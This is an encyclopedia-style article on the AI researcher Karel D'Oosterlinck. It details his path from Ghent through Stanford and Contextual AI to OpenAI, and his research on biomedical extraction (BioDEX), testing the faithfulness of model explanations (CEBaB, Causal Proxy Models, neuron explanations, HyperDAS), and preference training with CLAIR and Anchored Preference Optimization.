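# Karel D'Oosterlinck: career, research and public views on interpretability and alignment

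## Career and publications: Ghent, Stanford, Contextual AI and OpenAI

Karel D'Oosterlinck is a Belgian AI researcher who received a doctorate from Ghent University in 2025 and was working at OpenAI by February 2026. Most of D'Oosterlinck's research concerns language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and that people can adapt to tasks such as classifying documents or answering questions. Some of this research tests whether explanations of the models are true, and some involves training models on pairs of better and worse answers. D'Oosterlinck has also done applied work, mostly on extracting information from medical and other specialist texts.

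A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and a training procedure rather than a programmer sets the numbers in it. Anyone who runs one can inspect every step of the calculation and still not know why it produced a particular answer. Interpretability is the study of that question. Alignment is the effort to make a system behave as its developers intend, which is difficult for a related reason: developers choose the training examples and procedure but control the resulting behaviour only indirectly.

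D'Oosterlinck's dissertation, *Interpreting and Aligning Large Language Models* (2025), approaches both subjects partly through counterfactuals, which are versions of a text or situation in which one thing changes and all else stays the same. For example, a restaurant review that praises the food and complains about the waiter could be rewritten to praise the waiter too, with the praise for the food unchanged. If a model that predicts star ratings then gives a higher one, the service made the difference, and an explanation of the model should reflect that. The alignment work starts from preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with a label on the better one. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), by D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, points out that the label can show that an answer worth eight out of ten is better than one worth six, but not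 what either is worth. If the two answers differ in many ways, the label also doesn't show which difference mattered. A pair that differs in only one way would be close to a counterfactual.

### From Ghent to OpenAI

D'Oosterlinck first met Thomas Demeester and Chris Develder, the professors who later supervised the doctorate, during a master's thesis at Ghent. *Frozen Pretrained Transformers for Neural Sign Language Translation* (De Coster, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2021) was D'Oosterlinck's first publication and came out before the doctorate started. D'Oosterlinck was second of seven authors on the paper, which was about translating video of German sign language into written German. The standard dataset has just over eight thousand sentence pairs, very few for machine translation, so the team started from language models already trained on ordinary text, froze most of their parameters, and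 trained only the rest on sign language. With one such model, BERT, the team's system made a modest gain of one to two points over a system trained from scratch on BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

D'Oosterlinck began a doctorate in Ghent's Text-to-Knowledge group in November 2021. The Flemish research foundation FWO partly funded it through a fellowship for fundamental research. According to FWO's *Support programmes*, the scheme lets early-stage researchers carry out their own project to obtain a PhD.

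Two months in, D'Oosterlinck left for California. According to a personal home page, this was a one-year visit to Stanford's natural language processing group, starting in January 2022, under the guidance of the linguist Christopher Potts. The page's latest entry dates from September 2022, during the stay, so the year was a plan, and the page does not confirm when the visit ended. The connection with Stanford lasted longer. *In-Context Learning for Extreme Multi-Label Classification* (2024), by D'Oosterlinck, Khattab and colleagues, still lists both Ghent and Stanford as D'Oosterlinck's affiliations.

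In his dissertation, D'Oosterlinck calls the visit "a pivotal turning point in my academic development". His publication list supports this, as Potts co-authored eleven of its twelve entries. The exception is the sign-language paper, which predates the visit. His other regular collaborations also came through Stanford. Atticus Geiger and Zhengxuan Wu worked on both of the main interpretability papers. Jing Huang led a study of single-neuron explanations, which won the best paper award at a 2023 workshop. Huang then worked with D'Oosterlinck, Potts and Geiger again on HyperDAS, an interpretability paper that ML Anthology's *D'Oosterlinck, Karel* lists for ICLR 2025. Omar Khattab, who leads the development of DSPy, a toolkit for building programs from language model calls, brought D'Oosterlinck into a different line of work, described below.

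D'Oosterlinck then interned at Contextual AI under Douwe Kiela. In his dissertation, he credits the internship with settling what he would do after the doctorate, but gives no dates. It had ended by autumn 2024, since the acknowledgments, dated "Fall 2024", refer to it in the past tense. Most or all of it probably fell before August 2024, when the preference paper came out. His co-authors on that paper included Kiela and two people he thanks as colleagues at Contextual AI, Amanpreet Singh and Shikib Mehri.

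According to its repository record, D'Oosterlinck's dissertation, *Interpreting and Aligning Large Language Models*, entered the archive on 3 February 2025. D'Oosterlinck was at OpenAI a year later. On 6 February 2026, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted a passage from D'Oosterlinck's essay about using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, under the title "I spent $10,000 to automate my research at OpenAI with Codex". D'Oosterlinck mentions "my team" without naming it in the essay's opening, which is reproduced in a blog post, gu-log's *OpenAI Researcher Spends $10K/Month on Codex* (2026). No good source identifies the team or gives a start date, but D'Oosterlinck had joined by early February 2026, probably in the year after finishing the dissertation.

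### The dissertation and the division of labour

The dissertation begins with four short chapters that explain interpretability and alignment to readers without much technical background. Three long chapters then present published papers in full. The first paper is CEBaB, a benchmark of restaurant reviews for testing explanations. The second is *Causal Proxy Models*, which trains one model to explain another, and the third is the preference paper. D'Oosterlinck left out the applied work because it had little to do with the main argument.

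All of these papers have several authors, so it matters who did what, and the dissertation includes a statement for each.

CEBaB has eight joint first authors, listed alphabetically, so the order does not reflect their contributions. D'Oosterlinck reports working on almost everything: the mathematical definitions, code, experiments, analysis and writing, and adapting existing explanation methods to a common form so that they could be compared. The one reported exception is setting up the tasks for the crowdworkers who wrote and labelled the reviews. This is a substantial exception, because many readers will know CEBaB for its dataset.

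*Causal Proxy Models* has three first authors, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and Geiger. D'Oosterlinck claims a part in every aspect of it and sole responsibility for presenting it at the conference. D'Oosterlinck is the only first author of the preference paper and claims responsibility for every aspect of it, with the seven others in an advisory role. Across the three contribution statements, D'Oosterlinck's role changes from one of eight equal contributors to project lead, a common progression during a doctorate.

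These are a candidate's own accounts, but the examiners were in a good position to check them. Filip De Turck chaired the board. Its other voting members were Tijl De Bie, Tom Dhaene and A. Seza Doğruöz of Ghent, and Potts and Kiela of Stanford. Potts had co-written all three papers and Kiela the third, so they could have recognised a false claim about who did the work. It also meant that they were judging research they had co-written.

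### BioDEX: reading papers for drug side effects

D'Oosterlinck's largest applied project concerns drug safety. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires drug companies to monitor the biomedical literature for adverse drug events, cases in which a patient is harmed while taking a drug, and to file a report on each. Companies employ teams of specialists who read whole papers under time pressure, because a late or missing report can bring a heavy fine.

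D'Oosterlinck, Remy and colleagues (2023) recognized in *BioDEX* that this routine had unintentionally been producing training data for years. Earlier datasets relied on experts to mark the relevant phrases in each text, which is slow and keeps the collections small. The FDA's database already held expert summaries of published articles, but they weren't linked to the articles because reports cite their source in free text. The team extracted the title from each citation, looked for an article with exactly the same title, and discarded the report if there was none. This method loses many reports but makes few false matches. The resulting dataset covers 65,648 articles with abstracts, 19,433 of them with the full text, and 256,240 reports filed between 2012 and 2022.

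The task is to read a full paper and fill in the core of the report: whether the event was serious, the patient's sex, the drugs involved and the patient's reactions. Models were trained on articles published up to 2020 and tested on articles from 2021 and 2022. This matches real use, where the papers are always newer than the training data.

The team scored the answers with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), or 2PR/(P + R). Precision is the share of a model's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that the model found. F1 stays low if either of them is low. If a report lists four drugs and a model names two of them and nothing else, its precision is 100%, its recall 50%, and its F1 about 67%. In BioDEX, drugs and reactions each count for a third of the total, and seriousness and sex for a sixth each. A drug or reaction counts as correct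 only if the wording matches exactly, so synonyms get no credit.

The best model reached 59.1%, against an estimated 72.0% for people. The team based the human estimate on existing reports rather than on testing experts. Many articles have several reports, often from different companies describing the same event, and the team scored one such report against another as though it were a model's answer. Two reports on one article may also concern different patients, which lowers the agreement, so D'Oosterlinck and colleagues treat 72.0% as a lower bound. The gap between model and expert may well be larger than 13 points. A report picked at random from the whole dataset scores 24.3%, largely because seriousness and sex are easy to guess. The model covered nearly three quarters of the distance between that chance score and the human estimate.

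That model was FLAN-T5-Large, a fairly small open model that the team trained on about 9,600 articles. Its input was limited to the first 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each paper, though the median paper has more than 5,000. OpenAI's GPT-4, then new, got seven worked examples in its prompt and no further training, and scored 53.1% on a sample of 100 test papers. Nearly all of the gap came from two of the four fields. On validation data, both models scored about 93% on seriousness and sex, but the small model led by 62% to 51% on drugs and by 34% to 13% on reactions. The team suspects that training taught it the particular vocabulary of these reports, which helps a lot when answers must match exactly. The comparison therefore shows the value of thousands of examples in the right format more than which model understood the papers better. It also dates from 2023, so it doesn't show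 what current models can do.

The paper suggests using the models to decide which articles a specialist should read first, rather than to automate the reporting fully. The usual method is to search for the name of a drug or a reaction, which returns many articles that mention the word in some other connection. The trained model was better than a word search at finding articles in which a given reaction was part of an adverse event.

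### Coreference and very long lists of labels

Coreference resolution is the task of working out which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. The most accurate systems in 2023 ran a large language model many times over each document. A method by Vladimir Dobrovolskii needs much less computation. It uses one word to represent each phrase, links those words, and then recovers the full phrases. In *CAW-coref*, D'Oosterlinck, Bitew and colleagues (2023) found that this method made errors on phrases as ordinary as "Tom and Mary". It used the word "Tom" to represent both the pair and Tom alone. If the text later refers to Tom as "he" and to the pair as "they", both pronouns link to "Tom", and the system has to drop one of them because they cannot refer to the same thing.

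CAW-coref solved this problem by using the word "and" to represent the pair. This change alone raised F1 on a standard test from 80.7% to 81.6%, closing about a third of the gap to the best system, which scored 83.3%. That system used a model with 13 billion parameters, while CAW-coref used one with 355 million. Such phrases make up only about 1.2% of the total, so the gain is larger than one might expect. The method can't fully handle "Tom and Mary and David", which has six possible referents but only five words to represent them. It also misses pairs joined by a comma or a hyphen.

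The work with Khattab addressed classification tasks with ten thousand or more possible labels, too many to show a model in a prompt. In their program, Infer-Retrieve-Rank, a language model first processes the document and generates possible labels as free text. A search component then finds the real labels closest in meaning to those, and a second language model ranks the candidates. None of the components needs retraining. DSPy writes the prompts by trying different worked examples and keeping those that do best on about 50 labelled documents, which takes tens of minutes.

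D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested the program on three sets of snippets from job advertisements, which it had to match to entries in a European catalogue of about 13,900 skills and occupations. They measured the number of correct labels in its top ten as a share of the maximum possible. The program scored between 65% and 70% and beat the best specially trained system on each set, although the trained systems had learned from at least 138,000 examples. But on the same measure for the top five labels, one trained system tied with the program on one set and beat it on another by 61.5% to 59.6%.

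BioDEX has about 24,300 medical reactions as labels and entire papers as documents. The program scored 27.7% on it, against 46.8% for a model trained on about 11,500 examples. Plain search had already done far worse on BioDEX than on the job snippets. D'Oosterlinck and his co-authors suspect that a whole paper is hard to compress into the single list of numbers that such a search compares.

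## Experiments that test explanations of language models

An explanation of a model implies a prediction. In the example of the restaurant review, if the model gave one star fewer because of the bad service, it should add the star back when the review is rewritten to praise the waiter. D'Oosterlinck's work on interpretability tests such predictions. The dissertation defines an explanation method as a function that takes a model, an input and a description of a change to one concept in that input, and returns the expected change in the model's output. The explanation is faithful to the extent that this prediction is correct.

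The concepts are ideas that people use, such as quality of service, rather than single words or neurons. A complete list of the model's calculations would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it. Any shorter description leaves something out, so D'Oosterlinck assumes every explanation is partly wrong and asks how wrong it is.

The diner wrote only one review, and nobody can find out what the same person would have written after the same meal with a politer waiter. The experiments therefore have to use approximations.

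### Reviews with one thing changed

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had crowdworkers write the approximations for *CEBaB* (2022). The researchers took 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and asked the workers to change what a review said about one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) and leave the rest alone. Their toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", gets four stars. It gets five if the waiter is friendly and two if the lobster is terrible. Workers could also remove an aspect, and the example gets three stars without any mention of the lobster.

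This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers labelled each aspect of each text as positive, negative or unknown, and five gave each text a star rating. In 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the one the editor intended.

The team then trained four language models to predict the star ratings and ran them on both versions of each review. Comparing a model's two predictions shows what it responds to, even before any explanation is tested. Changing the food from bad to good raised the workers' ratings by 1.84 stars on average and BERT's by 1.90. The same change for service raised the workers' ratings by 0.98 stars and BERT's by 1.42, so BERT seems to have given service more weight than people did.

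Abraham and colleagues score an explanation method by how well it predicts the change in a model's output when a review is edited. The model outputs a probability for each possible rating. If N(x) is its list of probabilities for the original review and N(x′) the list for the edited one, the real change is N(x′) − N(x). The explanation method must predict this change from only the original review and a description of the edit. Its error score is the distance between the real and predicted changes, averaged over all pairs of reviews, so lower is better.

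The distance has three versions. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two changes, meaning which ratings become more or less likely and in what proportion. It is 0 when the directions match and averages about 1 for random guesses. The difference of norms compares only the sizes of the changes. Euclidean distance, or L2, is the straight-line distance and depends on both direction and size.

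In an invented example with three classes (positive, neutral and negative), the model gives the original review probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, and the edited review 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The real change is (0.5, 0.1, −0.6), and an explanation method predicts a change of (0.3, 0.1, −0.4).

- The norms, or lengths, of the two changes are √(0.5² + 0.1² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.79 and √(0.3² + 0.1² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.51, so they differ by about 0.28.
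- The cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 0.40 (the sum of the products of matching entries) divided by the product of the two norms, or about 0.996, which leaves a distance of about 0.004.
- The Euclidean distance is √(0.2² + 0² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28.

The method got the direction almost exactly right and made the change about a third too small.

### A baseline that is hard to beat

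Abraham and colleagues name six established methods and report scores for each, though they write at one point that they tested five. The count in the dissertation's overview is also six, plus a simple baseline.

To predict how a friendlier waiter would change the model's output for the lobster review, the baseline finds a review of another meal with the labels that the edited review should have: good food, good decor, good service and no mention of noise. It runs the model on that review and subtracts the output for the original, without analysing how the model works. The table gives the errors for BERT with five possible star ratings.

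| Method | How it predicts the change | Cosine | Euclidean | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | Subtracts one random set of probabilities from another | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Baseline | Runs the model on another review with the right labels | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | Fits a simple regression from the four labels to the model's output, then changes one label | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
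| INLP | Deletes from the model's internal numbers whatever reveals the concept to a linear classifier | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| CONEXP | Compares average outputs for reviews with and without the new label | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | Trains another version of the model to ignore the concept | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | Measures how sensitive the output is to an internal direction linked to the concept | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
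| ConceptSHAP | Divides credit for the output among the concepts | 1.11 | 1.25 | 0.56 |

In the dissertation, D'Oosterlinck slightly overstates the result when he says that the baseline gave the most accurate interpretations. S-Learner had a lower Euclidean error than the baseline for all four models, and INLP did slightly better on direction for two of them. On GPT-2, S-Learner matched or beat the baseline on every measure. But for the other three models, no established method beat the baseline on all three measures, which is still a poor result for methods that researchers were using to explain models.

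A method can keep its Euclidean error down by predicting almost no change, because a guess near zero is never very far off. TCAV nearly ties with the baseline on this measure, although its directions are no better than random. Its Euclidean error is also close to its error in size, which suggests that it predicts almost no change.

The comparison was arguably unfair, since D'Oosterlinck had to adapt the methods to answer this question and some were designed for different ones. TCAV originally counted how many inputs a concept pushes towards a given class. INLP and CausaLM can only estimate what happens when a review stops mentioning a concept, not when bad service becomes good. The baseline is also given the labels of the review it is meant to approximate. These differences explain some of the low scores, but the methods are still poor at estimating what the model would do if the service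 improved.

The edits are imperfect too. One pair is "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The only intended difference is that the first is negative about the ambiance and the second doesn't mention it, but the rating goes from one star to five. Such cases seem to be a minority. The data contains two separate edits for 176 combinations of a review and an editing goal, and the ratings of most of these pairs were within one star of each other.

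The domain is narrow, and the models were small even by 2022 standards. Abraham and colleagues reply that one simple task is enough for a negative result. This seems right, since a method that can't predict how a small model responds to a mention of a rude waiter is unlikely to work on a harder task. A success on the same data would be weaker evidence, because it might not extend to harder tasks.

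### Training one model to explain another

In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022), Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained a model to make these predictions, since the existing methods made them poorly. A Causal Proxy Model (CPM) starts as a copy of the original model. It is then trained to match the original's output on ordinary reviews and, when given a review and a hypothetical change to it, to produce the output the original would give for the edited review.

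The first task has a simple loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

L_mimic = CE(N(x), P(x))

N is the original model, P is the proxy, and CE is cross-entropy, which grows as the proxy's probabilities move away from the original's. Wu and colleagues tried two designs for the second task.

CPM-IN changes the input. It adds an artificial word t to the end of the review, with a different word for each possible change, such as "service becomes positive". The loss is

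L_IN = CE(N(x′), P(x; t))

The original model processes the edited review x′, while the proxy gets only the unedited review x and the extra word. The proxy can reduce this loss only by learning how the edit would change the original model's output.

CPM-HI changes the proxy's hidden state, the numbers it computes between input and output. It reserves a block of them for each concept (in BERT, 192 numbers in the tenth layer). To give the lobster review good service, the procedure runs the proxy on some other review that praises the service, copies the numbers in the service block, and pastes them into the proxy's run on the lobster review. The loss is

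L_HI = CE(N(x′), P_{H←H_s}(x))

where H is the block and H_s is its value on the other review. The pasted block is the proxy's only sign that anything has changed, so training pushes the information about service into that block.

After training, the proxy no longer needs edited reviews. Its explanation is its own output under the hypothetical change minus the original model's output on the real review.

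The best earlier scores on BERT were 0.59 for cosine, 0.74 for Euclidean distance and 0.44 for norms, taking the best method separately for each measure. CPM-IN reduced these to 0.35, 0.45 and 0.24, and CPM-HI was about as good. Both used 19,684 training pairs made from the human edits. Wu and colleagues also tried a cheaper source of pairs, real reviews whose labels match except on one aspect. With these, CPM-IN scored 0.46, 0.63 and 0.39, so it kept between a quarter and just over half of its improvement over the earlier methods, depending on the measure.

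The earlier methods had not trained on any edited reviews, so the extra data might explain the gain. Wu and colleagues gave S-Learner the same human edits, and its Euclidean error on BERT fell only from 0.74 to 0.73. But S-Learner reduces every review to four labels, so it could have made little use of the edits.

GPT-3 provided a stronger baseline. The team showed it some examples of edits, had it write the edited review, and ran the original model on the result. With human edits as examples, this method was usually only slightly worse than the best proxy. When the model being explained was an LSTM, an older type of network, it did better than CPM-HI on all three measures. Wu and colleagues object that querying GPT-3 for every explanation is slow and costly. Language models have since become much better at rewriting text, so this approach would probably do better today.

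One objection is that the proxy is also a neural network, as opaque as the one it explains. D'Oosterlinck raises this in the dissertation and answers that an explanation method should produce accurate estimates, and that it doesn't matter how it produces them. This answer works if the aim is to know what the model would do, but less well if the aim is to understand why, since a correct prediction from a proxy doesn't reveal the steps inside the original. The proxy also covers only the four concepts it was trained on, so testing whether the model was reacting to prices, for example, would require new labels and more training.

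Wu and colleagues also suggest replacing the original model with its proxy. The proxies predict star ratings about as well as the models they copy, so a developer could use one model to both predict and explain. A proxy also explains its own predictions more accurately than the original model's. For the LSTM, the Euclidean error of CPM-HI falls from 0.54 to 0.42. The reserved blocks also give a rough view of how the proxy uses individual words. In one review, "loud" counted most against the restaurant through the noise block, while "friendly", "waiter" and "delicious" counted in its favour through the service block, even though "delicious" has nothing to do with service.

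### Explanations of single neurons

In May 2023, OpenAI published explanations of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion parameters. A neuron is one number that the model computes for each token, and it "activates" when that number is above zero. GPT-4 wrote the explanations, short phrases such as "days of the week". GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict the neuron's activity on ten passages, and the explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

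D'Oosterlinck was third author of *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), which treated each phrase explaining a neuron as a claim that could be false. The team randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6%.

The observational test checks whether a neuron activates on everything its explanation covers and on nothing else. On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the examples that their explanations covered (precision), and the explanations covered 50% of the examples that activated the neurons (recall). The average F1 was 0.56, even though these were supposed to be the best explanations. Pairing them with random neurons gave an F1 of zero, so they did capture something about their own neurons. The "days of the week" neuron activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also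 activated in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

Huang and colleagues show how a bad explanation can get a high score. A neuron might activate only on "2000" but have the explanation "year 2000 and 2001", which is half false. Of the ten passages used for scoring, five are the ones that activate the neuron most, so they contain "2000", and the other five are random. The error can be detected only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵, or about 0.5%. Among the 300 neurons, higher GPT-4 scores did not go with higher F1 scores, though all the GPT-4 scores were in a narrow range near the top.

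The vague wording of the explanations is part of the problem. For example, one is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark counts. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language than in English.

A neuron could also activate on a concept without the model using it. The intervention test checks for this by copying values from one input to another, much as CPM-HI does. For example, the model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The experimenters replace a neuron's value for this prompt with its value for "The year after 2000 is". If the model uses that neuron to represent the year, it should now answer 2001.

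They never found a task where changing one neuron had such an effect, so they changed groups of neurons together. For numbers, verbs, places and expressions of time, they picked the neurons that GPT-4's explanations most confidently linked to the concept. Except for numbers, changing these neurons had about as much effect as changing neurons picked at random. The effect was far larger when they used a simpler rule and picked the neurons whose activity most closely followed the concept in the test sentences. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this rule accounted for 80% of the effect.

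D'Oosterlinck writes in his dissertation that almost none of the interpretations held up. That is a fair description of the intervention test, but the explanations did better in the observational test, where they were roughly half right. Both tests used one old model, and Huang and colleagues warn that neurons in newer architectures may behave differently.

### Finding where a concept is stored

A concept may be spread over many of a model's internal numbers rather than stored in a single neuron. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), again including D'Oosterlinck, searched for such patterns in Llama3-8B, which has more than five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL. The model represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, and a concept may correspond to certain weighted combinations of them. An earlier method, distributed alignment search, learns these combinations by adjusting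 them until swapping their values between two prompts changes the output as expected. But researchers have to specify which token to look at, and trying them all is slow.

HyperDAS trains a second network to find which token and which combination of the model's internal numbers hold a concept. The network gets a plain English description of the concept, such as "the country of a city", and the model's internal numbers for two prompts. Given "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris", it picks out "Paris" and "nna", the last piece of "Vienna". It then copies the country part from "Paris" to "nna", and the model completes the first prompt with "France".

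RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether a swap changes the attribute it targets and leaves the others alone. For example, replacing Albert Einstein's field of study with Marie Curie's should change physics to chemistry, but replacing only his birth year should leave his field as physics. The score averages the success rates for changing the target and for preserving everything else. HyperDAS scored 84.7% with a separate network for each of five subject areas and 80.7% with one network for all of them, compared with 76.0% for the best earlier method. It needed about 2.4 times as much computing power in the one comparison that Sun and colleagues report. For Nobel laureates, it changed the targeted attribute only 55% of the time, no better than the earlier method.

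The objection to Causal Proxy Models applies more strongly to HyperDAS, because HyperDAS is supposed to show where a model stores information, while a proxy only has to predict correctly. A powerful enough HyperDAS network could get a high score by pushing the model towards the right answer, without finding anything that was already there. To guard against this, Sun and colleagues hid from the network which attribute the prompt asked about, because otherwise it could learn to do nothing whenever the answer was supposed to stay the same. They also made it match tokens one to one, which prevented it from blending many of them together.

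The best version of HyperDAS usually reads a concept from the last token of a name and writes to the token before it, although both should happen in the same place if the concept has a location. When Sun and colleagues made HyperDAS treat the two prompts alike, its score fell to 76.9%, hardly better than the earlier method, and to 54.8% with one network for all five areas. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the freedom to treat the prompts differently rather than from locating concepts more accurately. HyperDAS also assumes that concepts take the form of simple weighted combinations, and it would miss any that the model stores in a more complicated way.

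## Experiments on training models with preferences

D'Oosterlinck wanted the pairs of answers that developers use to train chatbots to be as tightly controlled as the edited reviews in CEBaB. In his dissertation, he gives the example of a diner who prefers pizza to cobblestones. A cook would learn almost nothing from that preference, but much more from knowing that the diner likes wood-fired pizza with a thin crust.

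In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, published in the journal TACL in April 2025, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe two faults in preference training, one in the data and one in the objective. The fault in the data is that the two answers in a pair often differ in ways unrelated to quality. In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, for example, a pair is two replies to the same Reddit post. Training pushes a model towards anything that separates the better answers from the worse ones, so if the better ones happen to be longer, the model may learn only to write more.

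Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method, trains a model to raise the likelihood of the better answer relative to the worse one. The fault in its objective is that it controls only the gap between them, not whether the better answer becomes more likely in absolute terms. Sometimes the better answer shouldn't become more likely. UltraFeedback, a popular set of preference pairs, contains answers from an older generation of models. About 80% of its better answers come from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that Meta released in 2024, so Llama could get worse by imitating them.

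### Revising one answer instead of judging two

Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR) addresses the fault in the data. The model in training, here Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers a prompt. GPT-4-turbo, a stronger model, then receives the prompt and the answer, with instructions to act as a teacher who minimally improves a student's work. It is told to make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy everything that needs no correction. GPT-4-turbo writes out its reasoning before the revision, which is then paired with the original as the better answer.

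In one of the team's examples, the prompt contains a table of five restaurants and asks how relevant "A restaurant in Paris" is to it. Llama wrote that two of the five are in Paris. The revision corrects this to three and keeps the outline of the answer. It isn't quite minimal, because it also adds a remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital" that doesn't correct any error.

More commonly, the model writes two answers and a judge picks the better one. If both are wrong, the chosen answer is still wrong, and a weak model may need many rounds before it improves. A reviser can fix a bad answer in one step. D'Oosterlinck adds that revising may even take less work, since correcting one mathematical argument is sometimes easier than comparing two.

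The team measured how similar the two answers in each pair were by the share of their distinct tokens that appeared in both. This was 43% for CLAIR, 39% for pairs of Llama answers, 24% when GPT-4-turbo wrote the better answer from scratch, and 18% for UltraFeedback's pairs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues write that CLAIR wins "by a wide margin", but it leads the pairs of Llama answers by only four percentage points. Turning one answer in a CLAIR pair into the other still takes about 1,100 single-character edits on average.

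### Fixing the direction as well as the gap

Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) deals with the fault in the objective. Like DPO, it compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before the training began. Each answer y to a prompt x has a reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the probability the model now gives the answer, π_ref is the probability the frozen copy gives it, and β is a constant that the team set to 0.1. The reward starts at zero, rises if the answer becomes more likely and falls if it becomes less likely. Small changes in the probability of each token add up over a long answer. In an answer of 400 tokens, a reward of 1 means that each token has become about 2.5% more likely on average.

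In the three losses below, r_w is the reward of the better answer, r_l is the reward of the worse one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1.

L_DPO = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

L_APO-zero = −σ(r_w) + σ(r_l)

L_APO-down = σ(r_w) − σ(r_w − r_l)

Training tries to make the loss as low as possible. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the rewards, so it is the same for three very different outcomes:

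| Rewards (better, worse) | Change in likelihood | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | Both answers rise | 0.127 | −0.222 | 0.072 |
| (1, −1) | The better rises, the worse falls | 0.127 | −0.462 | −0.150 |
| (−1, −3) | Both answers fall | 0.127 | −0.222 | −0.612 |

The gap is 2 in every row, so −log σ(gap) is always 0.127. APO-zero's loss is lowest where the better answer's likelihood rises and the worse one's falls, while APO-down's is lowest where both fall and the worse one's falls further. When APO-down training starts, its two terms push the better answer's likelihood up and down equally, so at first only the worse answer's likelihood falls. As the gap grows, the upward push weakens, and the better answer's likelihood begins to fall too.

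APO-zero therefore suits pairs whose preferred answer is better than what the model would write, and APO-down suits a model that already writes better answers than both. D'Oosterlinck compares this to showing a class two exam answers, one good and one even better. A struggling student would improve by copying either, while an outstanding student would get worse by copying them but could still learn from the difference between them. A developer has to know which case applies before choosing an objective, but many datasets contain both. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest that future versions could use a separate model to score each pair and choose the objective accordingly.

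The experiments compared APO mainly with DPO and Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Winnie Xu and Douwe Kiela of the APO team had also worked on. KTO requires only single answers labelled good or bad. The team derived a version for pairs, which compares each reward with an estimate of how far the model as a whole has moved from its starting point. Because that estimate is never negative, this version, like APO-zero, pushes up the probability of the better answer.

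### The Llama-3 experiment

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts:

- **CLAIR:** Llama's answer and GPT-4-turbo's revision of it.
- **Own answers, judged:** two answers by Llama, with GPT-4-turbo choosing the better one.
- **Outside answers, judged:** answers by other models, with the judgments already in UltraFeedback.
- **GPT-4-turbo from scratch:** Llama's answer as the worse one and an independent answer by GPT-4-turbo as the better one.

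The last dataset is a control. Its better answers come from the same strong model as CLAIR's, so the two datasets should work about equally well if only that model's strength mattered. The team removed badly formatted output and revisions that changed the length too much, which left about 29,000 CLAIR pairs, although the abstract gives 32,000.

The team trained Llama on each dataset with DPO, APO-zero, APO-down, the paired version of KTO, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate the better answers. Each run went through its data 18 times, and the team saved a copy of the model (a checkpoint) after each pass. The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of about a thousand difficult questions with known answers, with GPT-3.5-turbo marking the models' responses. Its ranking of models correlates at 0.96 with that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers.

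Llama scored 41.45% before the extra training, about 17 percentage points below GPT-4-turbo. The table shows the change in points for the best of the 18 checkpoints, with the average over all 18 in brackets.

| Dataset | DPO | KTO, paired | SFT | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 0.55 (−1.68) | 2.15 (0.79) | 0.95 (−1.63) | 7.65 (2.93) | −1.05 (−5.22) |
| Own answers, judged | 4.00 (0.56) | 2.45 (−0.51) | 0.65 (−0.91) | 4.65 (0.02) | 3.65 (1.60) |
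| Outside answers, judged | 1.10 (−0.74) | −1.00 (−2.89) | −1.95 (−1.63) | 0.80 (−1.99) | 2.70 (0.64) |
| GPT-4-turbo from scratch | −5.00 (−6.94) | −1.20 (−5.21) | 2.45 (0.49) | −1.70 (−2.72) | −6.50 (−12.51) |

One entry must contain an error: for SFT on outside answers, the best checkpoint is lower than the average.

The combination of CLAIR and APO-zero did best, gaining 7.65 points and closing 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. On the same CLAIR pairs, DPO gained almost nothing and APO-down made the model worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues would expect APO-down to do badly here, because GPT-4-turbo's revisions are better than Llama's answers and APO-down makes them less likely. They would also expect it to do best on the outside answers, most of which come from weaker models, and it did. The results on Llama's own answers are less clear, because APO-zero had the best checkpoint and APO-down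 the best average. The better of two Llama answers is only slightly better than a typical one, so neither objective is an obvious fit.

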